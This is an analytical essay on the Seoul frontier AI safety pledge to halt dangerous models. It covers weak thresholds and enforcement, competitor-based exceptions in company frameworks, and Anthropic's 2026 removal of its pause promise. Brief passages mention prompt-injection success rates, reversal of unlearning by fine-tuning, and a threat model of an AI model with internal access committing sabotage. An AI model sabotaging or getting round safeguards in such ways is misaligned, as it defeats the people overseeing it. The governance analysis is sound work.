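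A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post made the same point about the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published. The commenter wrote that in all of them, company leaders decide when mitigations are sufficient and do not commit to explaining their reasoning. The commenter thought OpenAI's policy came closest to improving on this, because it at least described the risk category that mitigations had to bring a model down from.

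The best reply to the critics is that the pledge removes one opportunity for wishful thinking. Koessler and colleagues observe that once companies have estimated a risk, they have strong incentives to argue that it is acceptable. A company that has already published its threshold can't do this without visibly changing the threshold.

But a company can still adjust the risk estimate, "with an added veneer of plausibility", as Koessler and colleagues put it. They suggest using more assessors, including outsiders, and giving each only part of the problem so that no single assessor controls the total. For a biological attack, separate assessors might estimate how much a model helps with the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, formulating it and releasing it.

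This helps against one biased assessor, but much less against a bias they all share. If the overall risk is the product of five probabilities and each assessor sets theirs a fifth too low, the result is about a third of the correct figure. Independent assessors would protect better against this, but the Seoul commitments do not require them.

### Blunt tests and vague thresholds

A company can also continue developing or deploying a model because nobody can show that it has exceeded the risk threshold. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that existing evaluations were easy to manipulate and that small changes to a model could have big consequences, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. They added that testing a general-purpose model may reveal little about the risks of the applications that other companies build on it.

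The thresholds were vague too. In Stein-Perlman's assessment, Anthropic had largely translated its ASL-3 capability threshold into specific tests, OpenAI and Google had not done this for theirs, and the other signatories had no thresholds. A commenter pointed out that there was no established science of elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do, and that the companies' test suites contained very few tasks. A low score might therefore mean only that the testers had not tried hard enough. If the threshold is "significant" help to a non-expert, two competent testers could also disagree about whether the same results crossed it.

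None of this has to favour the company, because it can decide in advance to count uncertainty against the model. Raman and colleagues describe two ways of reading a trial that measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Suppose the threshold is a 20-point rise in the share of novices who succeed, and the trial finds a rise of 12 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 22. If the company looks only at the 12-point estimate, the model is below the threshold. If it looks at the upper end of the interval, the model might be above the threshold, and the company needs a larger, more precise trial before it can proceed.

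For vague thresholds, Raman and colleagues repeat the UK government's 2023 advice to make them specific enough for different evaluators to agree.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*. This is good evidence against the claim that imprecise tests always let a company avoid acting. It is weaker evidence that the pledge would stop a model, because these companies responded with tighter security, access controls and monitoring, which were a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a model.

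### Whether a risk ever "cannot" be mitigated

Stein-Perlman thought that whether a company's mitigations were sufficient was as crucial as where it set its thresholds, and just as hard to pin down in a commitment. A company that wanted to proceed could always add another filter, run another round of refusal training or restrict access to fewer customers, and so never have to admit that mitigations "cannot" reduce the risk enough. A commenter on his post saw similar optimism in the assumption behind safety frameworks generally, that a company only has to apply the right safeguards once a model becomes dangerous. The commenter thought there might be no time left to develop them by then.

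The reply is that the pledge requires the risk to be below the threshold, not just a plan to get it there. A company would also have to defend its claim against considerable evidence that safeguards fail. In tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, attackers given ten attempts at a prompt injection (an input designed to get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded about half the time. Researchers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others reversed this by retraining the models on fewer than 100 examples.

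The claim that a model's risks have been mitigated is hardest to defend for a company that publishes the model's weights, since it cannot rely on filters or limits on access. If retraining also removes the safeguards the developer built into the model, the developer may have no mitigation left.

The objection has more force for a company that keeps its weights private, because it can combine many imperfect safeguards and outsiders will struggle to prove that the combination is inadequate. Raman and colleagues recommend that some thresholds ignore mitigations, because attackers can get around virtually all current ones. A dangerous capability would then be enough to stop a model, and nobody would have to settle what "cannot" means. Such a rule would be stricter than the Seoul pledge, but it would also rule out some models that a careful company might be able to offer safely to a few vetted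 users.

### Nobody to punish a breach

The most common objection was that a company could break the pledge without consequences. The Center for AI Safety, in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* (2024), called such policies "voluntary and unenforceable" and argued that the profit motive can erode safety practices even at companies with the best intentions. DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) argued that companies risked little by signing because the pledge lacked enforcement. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told TechRepublic that he had seen no mention of consequences.

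Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Computer Weekly that companies have all the leverage in a voluntary system "because they can simply decide to walk away". He contrasted this with medicines, where a regulator can refuse approval or take a product off the market.

The best answer to the critics came from a reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter who described having a fair amount of experience with voluntary commitments in other industries. Breaking a public promise makes a company look untrustworthy to the public, regulators and its own employees. The company may also be liable for deceptive advertising if it used its safety practices to sell a product, or for misleading shareholders if it is listed. Large organisations also find it easier to create teams and procedures than to get rid of them. On this view, an employee who objects to a release, or an official who questions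 it, can quote the pledge.

Most of these consequences follow only if somebody notices the breach, and Stein-Perlman thought that people paid almost no attention to what the existing policies said or whether companies followed them. His example was OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The company announced that the model was at medium risk or below under its framework, but it had not published the scorecard of results it had promised. Computer Weekly's report on the Seoul commitments mentioned another lapse. Four leading developers had agreed at the first summit, in November 2023, to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. According to Politico, three of them had not yet given the institute access by late April 2024.

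Many supporters of the pledge agreed that it was not enough by itself. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the signatory xAI, told reporters that the commitments would help lay the foundation for national regulation. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post gave the hypothetical example of water companies that voluntarily agree to assess the risk of sewage spills. The government could later make the same assessment compulsory, require the companies to publish it and dare them to object to something they had already accepted.

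Critics feared that the pledge would delay mandatory rules rather than lead to them. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data called self-regulation a "classic play" by powerful industries to stave off such rules. Davies worried that if governments waited too long to give regulators real powers, the industry would largely write the rules itself. When Computer Weekly asked the UK government when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date. California and the European Union have since legislated on frontier AI safety, so supporters who expected legislation to follow were at least partly right.

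### How companies kept their White House promises

The fullest evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from their earlier commitments to the White House. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, on subjects such as red-teaming, the security of model weights and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well all sixteen had kept the commitments by the end of 2024.

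The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each indicator, a company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

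The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Ten of the sixteen companies have also signed the Seoul commitments, and their scores average 63%.

Some of the promises fared much worse than others:

- All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues note is something the market rewards anyway.
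- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.
- Eight companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for instance by paying bounties.
- Eleven scored zero on the security of model weights, and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

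A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and they have good reasons to keep their security measures private. Other scores may be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Many companies also got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound only because they did not make models that produce any.

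The study cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because some companies might have taken the same steps anyway. None of the eight commitments required a company to give up a model, so a high score is weak evidence that a company would honour the Seoul pledge. The results do support the critics on monitoring. The White House had set up no mechanism to monitor the promises, and almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the sixteen had promised.

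Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies report on each commitment, for example six months after signing. The Seoul commitments include a promise of openness about implementation, but no such standard of evidence.

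## Exceptions for competitors' behaviour, October 2024 to April 2025

Critics in 2024 mostly focused on companies that might break the pledge. But a company that keeps it may still not prevent misuse if a rival deploys an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, because anyone who wants to misuse AI can use the rival's model instead. The pledge has no provision for that case. Between October 2024 and April 2025, four signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) added their own provisions for it to their safety frameworks.

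### Two readings of the silence

Read strictly, the promise holds whatever rivals do. Its only condition concerns the company's own mitigations and thresholds, and the words "at all" leave little room for an unwritten exception. An explicit exception would have been easy to draft in May 2024, because METR had proposed one the year before and Anthropic's first policy included a narrow one for emergencies.

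On a looser reading, the pledge lets each company decide, when it sets its thresholds, whether competitors' behaviour matters. The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published lets a company define its thresholds by deployment context or other factors, which could include the models already on the market. A company could then limit only its model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing models, rather than the total risk it poses. On this reading, a rival's release would not suspend the pledge, but it would make the threshold harder to cross.

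How risky a company judges its model to be therefore depends on the baseline it uses. If it compares the model with whatever tools people can get today, every dangerous release by a rival makes the next model look safer. A rival's release has no such effect when the baseline is fixed at the tools people had in some past year.

### Anthropic's footnote

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, contains an exception in a footnote to a sentence about how the company changes the policy. It applies if another frontier developer passes a capability threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" then, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be small.

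In return, Anthropic committed to acknowledging the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. It did not promise to verify what the rival had built, to stay safer than the rival, or to keep its safeguards above any minimum. Since the footnote concerns changes to the policy, the board would presumably have had to approve the decision, and Anthropic would have had to publish the new text before it took effect.

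However, a rival's release could not change the threshold for weapons, because Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with its model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It explained that it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating. For the safeguards, its testers had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools", but Anthropic did not specify whether those tools included other companies' models.

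In the summary at the front of the same document, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and said the policy helped to satisfy its Seoul commitments. The document did not mention until the footnote on page 12 that a competitor's behaviour could change the safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that this "escape clause" made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic moved the subject to an appendix on competitors, which appears in the contents list.

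### Google's reservation and Meta's "uniquely enable"

In the second version of its framework, dated 4 February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This is the broadest of the four provisions. It applies to the whole framework, and Google set no trigger or conditions for invoking it and did not promise to announce doing so.

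Google also included a narrower provision on security, under which it might adjust the recommended level of protection for a model's weights if the model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Those models would be evidence that a capability was less dangerous than Google had feared. For a model that could fully automate AI research, Google recommended security at level 4 on a scale developed by RAND, a US research institute, which would protect against theft by states. But it stressed that the whole industry would have to adopt this level of security.

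By September 2025, Google had removed the "may depend" sentence from the framework's overview. Marginal risk then appeared in the rules for releasing a model. The April 2026 version lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors Google considers when judging the remaining risk of misuse. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, the marginal risk of releasing its own is probably low.

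Meta (2025) instead built the comparison with rivals into the threshold itself. It published its framework a day before Google's second version and described it as in line with the Seoul commitments. Meta promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the framework's threat scenarios, such as a small group of unskilled people making a known biological weapon, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Its glossary defines this to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so a model does not meet the test if a rival's model would serve the attackers just as well.

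Meta's next level down works similarly. Meta will not release a model that gives "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario, though it may continue development. It defines uplift experiments as comparisons with people who have only existing resources, including "existing AI models". A rival's release of a dangerous model could therefore loosen both limits without Meta having to invoke an exception or tell anybody.

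In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy called the word "uniquely" unclear and asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Meta's glossary suggests that it would not count if another model could. It would probably still count if human experts could, because Meta's scenarios specify how skilled the attackers are, and experts do not help amateurs who have no access to them.

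Thresholds of this type have a reasonable motive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds alone may miss how people would use a system after its release. Meta likewise wanted to avoid treating a model as dangerous merely because it has a certain capability, since a model that repeats what is in a textbook adds little danger.

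But that does not require counting rivals' models as part of the baseline. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the 2025 document, still starts from catastrophic outcomes, but it considers only those that people could not bring about "without access to general-purpose AI". Most of its thresholds now depend on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, though one part of the critical level still uses the "uniquely enable" test.

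### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dates from 15 April 2025 and has the most detailed exception. It applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of the areas OpenAI tracks (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

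1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
3. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's because OpenAI cannot act on a forecast about a rival and may not lower its safeguards to the rival's level. But OpenAI did not commit, as Anthropic did, to argue for regulation. The first condition would be hard to meet for a system that a rival has developed but not released, because outsiders cannot test it.

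OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the four conditions but mentions only a rival that "releases a high-risk system". The framework also covers unreleased systems and Critical capabilities. For its own Critical models, OpenAI otherwise promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It is unclear whether the exception could lift that halt. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

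Competitors' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a second way, without the four conditions being met. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the factors it considers include "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. The group could decide that weaker safeguards are sufficient because a rival has already raised the risk, which would lower OpenAI's standard without a formal adjustment or a public acknowledgement. It could also, in principle, treat a reckless rival as a reason for more caution.

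As in Anthropic's policy, the weapons threshold itself is fixed. A model has High biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, regardless of what rivals have released since.

### Marginal and total risk: an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company sets its threshold at a 0.1% chance per year that its model will lead to a catastrophe. A rival's model already creates a yearly risk of 0.5%. The company's new model, with its safeguards on, would pose a yearly risk of 0.2% if it were the only such model in the world. That is twice the threshold, so under the strict reading of the pledge the company may not release the model.

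But most of the people who would misuse the new model could misuse the rival's instead. Of the 0.2%, 0.15 percentage points come from attacks that would happen anyway, and 0.05 points are new. The release would raise the combined risk from 0.5% to 0.55%. That increase is half the threshold, so a company that limits marginal risk may release the model.

If five companies reason this way and each adds 0.05 points, the combined risk reaches 0.75%, seven and a half times the threshold, even though each company passed its own test. The fifth company's release even looks more harmless than the first's, because it adds only a fourteenth to the existing risk of 0.7%, whereas the first added a tenth. OpenAI's second condition might not stop any of the five, since OpenAI has not said how large an increase counts as "meaningful".

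The strict reading does not make the world safe either. If all five companies hold back, the risk falls by only a third, from 0.75% to 0.5%, because the rival's model remains. That is still five times the threshold.

Holding back prevents more risk if the rival's model might later be withdrawn. Suppose that only one company is deciding, and that a government later forces the rival to withdraw its model. If the company held back, the risk from these models falls from 0.5% to zero. If it released its model, the risk falls from 0.55% to 0.2%, which is still twice the threshold. The company's model now accounts for all of that 0.2%, including the 0.15 points that did not count against it while the rival's model was available.

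The marginal test also favours whoever goes second, because the same model fails if the company releases it before the rival releases its own. And it depends on estimating the overlap between the two groups of attackers, which is probably even harder than estimating the model's total risk. If the overlap is 0.05 points instead of 0.15, the new model adds 0.15 points and fails the marginal test too. Williams and Freund warn that an exception like Anthropic's gives a company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it is not.

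### The case for exceptions

Supporters of exceptions argue that a company that holds back alone may achieve little. Google DeepMind (2025), announcing its second framework, called security "a collective-action problem", because one developer's protections benefit society much less if others do not adopt them. OpenAI similarly notes that its safeguards could reduce risk less if a rival's system is poorly protected.

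They also argue that a pause by careful companies alone can do harm, because it lets careless ones take the lead. Anthropic made this argument in 2026, adding that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. Williams and Freund criticise parts of Anthropic's new policy but agree that the collective action problem is real.

The first argument is convincing for some kinds of misuse, because an attacker needs only one badly protected model. It is much less convincing for models that might cause harm by acting autonomously. If one company loses control of its model, it is no less dangerous for a second company to lose control of its own. Google's 2026 framework seems to reflect this difference. Google counts the safeguards on other public models when it assesses the remaining risk of misuse, but does not list them when it assesses models that could automate AI research.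 OpenAI's exception covers AI self-improvement on the same terms as weapons.

The argument about the lead works only if the company is more careful than its rival by enough to outweigh the danger it adds. Each company would judge this for itself, and most would probably conclude that they were the more careful one. The argument also supports development better than deployment. A company can continue its research without offering a dangerous model to the public, though it would give up revenue that might pay for that research.

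### The case against

Opponents fear that each exception will justify the next. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". He thought its clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and that competitive pressure, not safety, drove its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Goldman and Kahn present his statement as criticism of the clause, but the words they quote are about the race to build AI smarter than humans, not the four conditions.

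The wording of the exceptions gives this fear some support. Suppose a careless developer appears to be about to train a dangerous model. Anthropic's 2024 footnote would allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards, but OpenAI's clause would not yet apply, because nothing has happened that OpenAI could confirm. If Anthropic then lowered its safeguards and released a model, OpenAI might have its confirmed case of a rival without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI had followed, Meta could compare its next model with both of theirs. All three companies would have kept to their frameworks, even if the careless developer never finished its model.

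OpenAI's fourth condition limits how far such a sequence can go. If every company had to stay safer than the rival it cited, none could become as careless as the least careful one. That minimum might be very low, but Anthropic, Google and Meta did not promise even that in their 2024 and 2025 documents. The race-to-the-bottom criticism therefore applies more fairly to the four provisions together than to OpenAI's alone.

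### Whether an exception fits the pledge

Anthropic's and OpenAI's exceptions conflict with the pledge. They lower the required safeguards without changing the capability threshold. Anthropic described its required safeguards as those intended to reduce a model's risk "to acceptable levels". If it accepted weaker ones because a rival had none, the model's own risk could exceed the level Anthropic considered acceptable, and the pledge forbids a signatory to proceed in that case. OpenAI's condition about overall risk does not prevent this, because it limits how much a release adds to the total risk from all models, not the risk of the model itself. In the invented example, a model with twice the permitted risk could satisfy the condition.

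The Seoul commitments let OpenAI choose its threshold, so it could answer that it would be adjusting that threshold. But the preamble allows for changes in the science, and a rival's decision to release a model is not such a change.

If a capability has been widely available for years and nobody has managed to misuse it, a company has learned something about the risk and may revise its threshold in good faith. Google's narrower provision on security fits the pledge for this reason, provided that Google does not read too much into a short period without harm. A model with a 0.5% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe has a 99.5% chance of causing none in its first year. Google's broader reservation does not fit the pledge, since it would let the company abandon protocols it needs in order to keep the pledge just because others had not adopted them.

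Meta's 2025 threshold complies with the letter of the pledge, because Meta published it in advance and a model that does not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe falls below it. But under Meta's definition, an intolerable risk could become tolerable because a competitor had released a similar model, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "intolerable". The definition would also make the promise to stop weakest when several companies reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time.

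Anthropic and Meta evidently saw no conflict between these provisions and the Seoul commitments, since both companies cited the commitments in the same documents. This is weak evidence for the looser reading, because both companies benefit from that reading. The strict reading fits the wording better. A signatory that believes pausing alone would do more harm than good has a serious argument for changing the pledge, but the pledge contains no such exception.

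## Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite that dropped the promise to pause. In the previous version, Anthropic had promised that any model capable of catastrophic harm would have measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed this language but did not weaken any existing safeguard. The rewrite therefore matters mainly for future models, especially when a developer cannot provide the safeguards a model needs, which is the situation the Seoul pledge addresses.

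### Two lists of safeguards

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low. It will argue for the industry-wide measures, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists are close together for some dangers and far apart for others:

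- Some models could help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon. For these, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. It expects to meet the industry-wide standard, which is a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Others could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make new weapons with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic will extend the same protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. The industry-wide standard would probably require security against theft by states, which Anthropic does not promise.
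- A model with wide access inside an AI company or a government could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic will report on what its models can do and how it monitors them, and expects to be able to argue convincingly that they will not do this.
- A model might automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic will run ambitious security projects, log and analyse its own AI development, and test its models for dangerous tendencies. But it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

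Anthropic also dropped a threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy has no threshold that low.

Williams and Freund describe the overall effect as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

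### When Anthropic still promises to delay

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic describes three scenarios. It promises to delay development and deployment in two of them.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
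| All competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| A competitor has one better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

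The appendix does not promise a delay in the case that worries Anthropic most, where a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Suppose two rivals are about to build highly capable models, one with strong safeguards and one without. The second rival alone is enough to release Anthropic from both of its promises to delay, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong measures. Anthropic would have to try to copy any better safeguard it could afford, but it would not have to wait until it had done so.

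Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Both promises depend on clear or strong evidence about rivals, so Anthropic also has no obligation to delay if it does not know what they are doing.

Both promises are also limited to highly capable models. In version 3.0, this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December. Under this version, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

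Doubling the pace is a high bar. If computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase. In the July revision, Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, keeping overall progress constant. It also acknowledged that the threshold had proved hard to define in measurable terms.

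A model that is dangerous only because it helps people make biological weapons need not be highly capable in this sense, so Anthropic does not promise in the appendix to delay it. The Seoul pledge covers any severe risk for which a company has set a threshold. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections for such models, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep them.

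Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only in these scenarios. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it is free to pause whenever it sees fit, and said this was also true under version 3.0. It now says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Any company is free to pause, so the clarification adds an intention but no obligation. Anthropic used this freedom in November 2026, when it delayed the release of its latest frontier model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

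### What Anthropic offers instead

Anthropic offers two kinds of document in place of the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists ambitious safety goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but describes as "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the models' benefits justify it.

Anthropic may defend a decision to go ahead by arguing in a Risk Report that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide. Outside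 experts have to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review at other times.

These documents should tell outsiders more about risk than a promise to pause did, especially about models that Anthropic uses only internally. But the company can publish a Risk Report concluding that a model's risk is high and still carry on. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would attract nearly as much scrutiny as breaking a promise to pause would have.

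### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also denied the company was making "any kind of U-turn", Futurism reported. In the policy, Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, in which careless developers set the pace if careful ones stop. It concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

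Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, added a reason unrelated to rivals' safeguards. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to slow down. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

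Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, a question that left much room for judgement. It concluded that the model could not, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A "yes" would only have obliged Anthropic to write an affirmative case about the risks of misaligned models, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. A company facing a pause that might last years would have a much stronger motive to answer "no".

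In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic described the uncertainty about thresholds as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Evidence this unclear persuaded few people, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.

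Anthropic also concluded that it might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's finding that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of achieving them, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

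Karnofsky's argument about incentives identifies a real problem, but it does not show that Anthropic had to drop the promise. The problem arises because the company that would have to pause also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Giving that decision to an outside body would ease this problem and keep the promise. Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations exist to review even its Risk Reports. Version 3.0 also leaves some of the incentive in place, because its two remaining promises to delay give Anthropic a reason not to call a model highly capable, or itself the clear leader.

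### The critics

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz made one of the longest cases against the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that it would now be harder for anyone to trust it or coordinate with it. He did not argue that Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would. He thought it better to abandon a promise openly than to break it quietly later, and thanked the company for the warning.

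Whether this is fair depends on how firm the promise had seemed. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

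Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supported version 3.0 but conceded that many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, which he said showed poor judgement. He also disclosed that staff had been discussing something like the new approach since January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic removed the promise from its published policy. He did not think the company had decided at any particular moment that its commitments were no longer firm.

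Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic had benefited from the stronger impression. He said the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment. He rejected the point about regulation, saying Anthropic had meant to show that such commitments worked so that governments could write them into law.

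Karnofsky believes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz objected that, if so, a company that stops promising to pause makes it harder to pass a law that requires pausing.

Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic was now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first. Under the exception in version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. He overlooks Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, but his objection is correct if the lead is narrow, or if the danger is a weapon rather than automated research.

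Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The six-week delay in November is some evidence against his prediction, but it was short and applied to a release rather than to training.

Chris Painter of METR liked the new policy's emphasis on public risk reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. He also saw the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models can do.

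Habryka agreed with Anthropic that the old policy was unworkable and should be abandoned, but he thought that those who break promises should be held accountable. The AI safety researcher known as davidad defended the decision more strongly. He argued that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as a first step towards an international agreement, but that such an agreement was no longer plausible.

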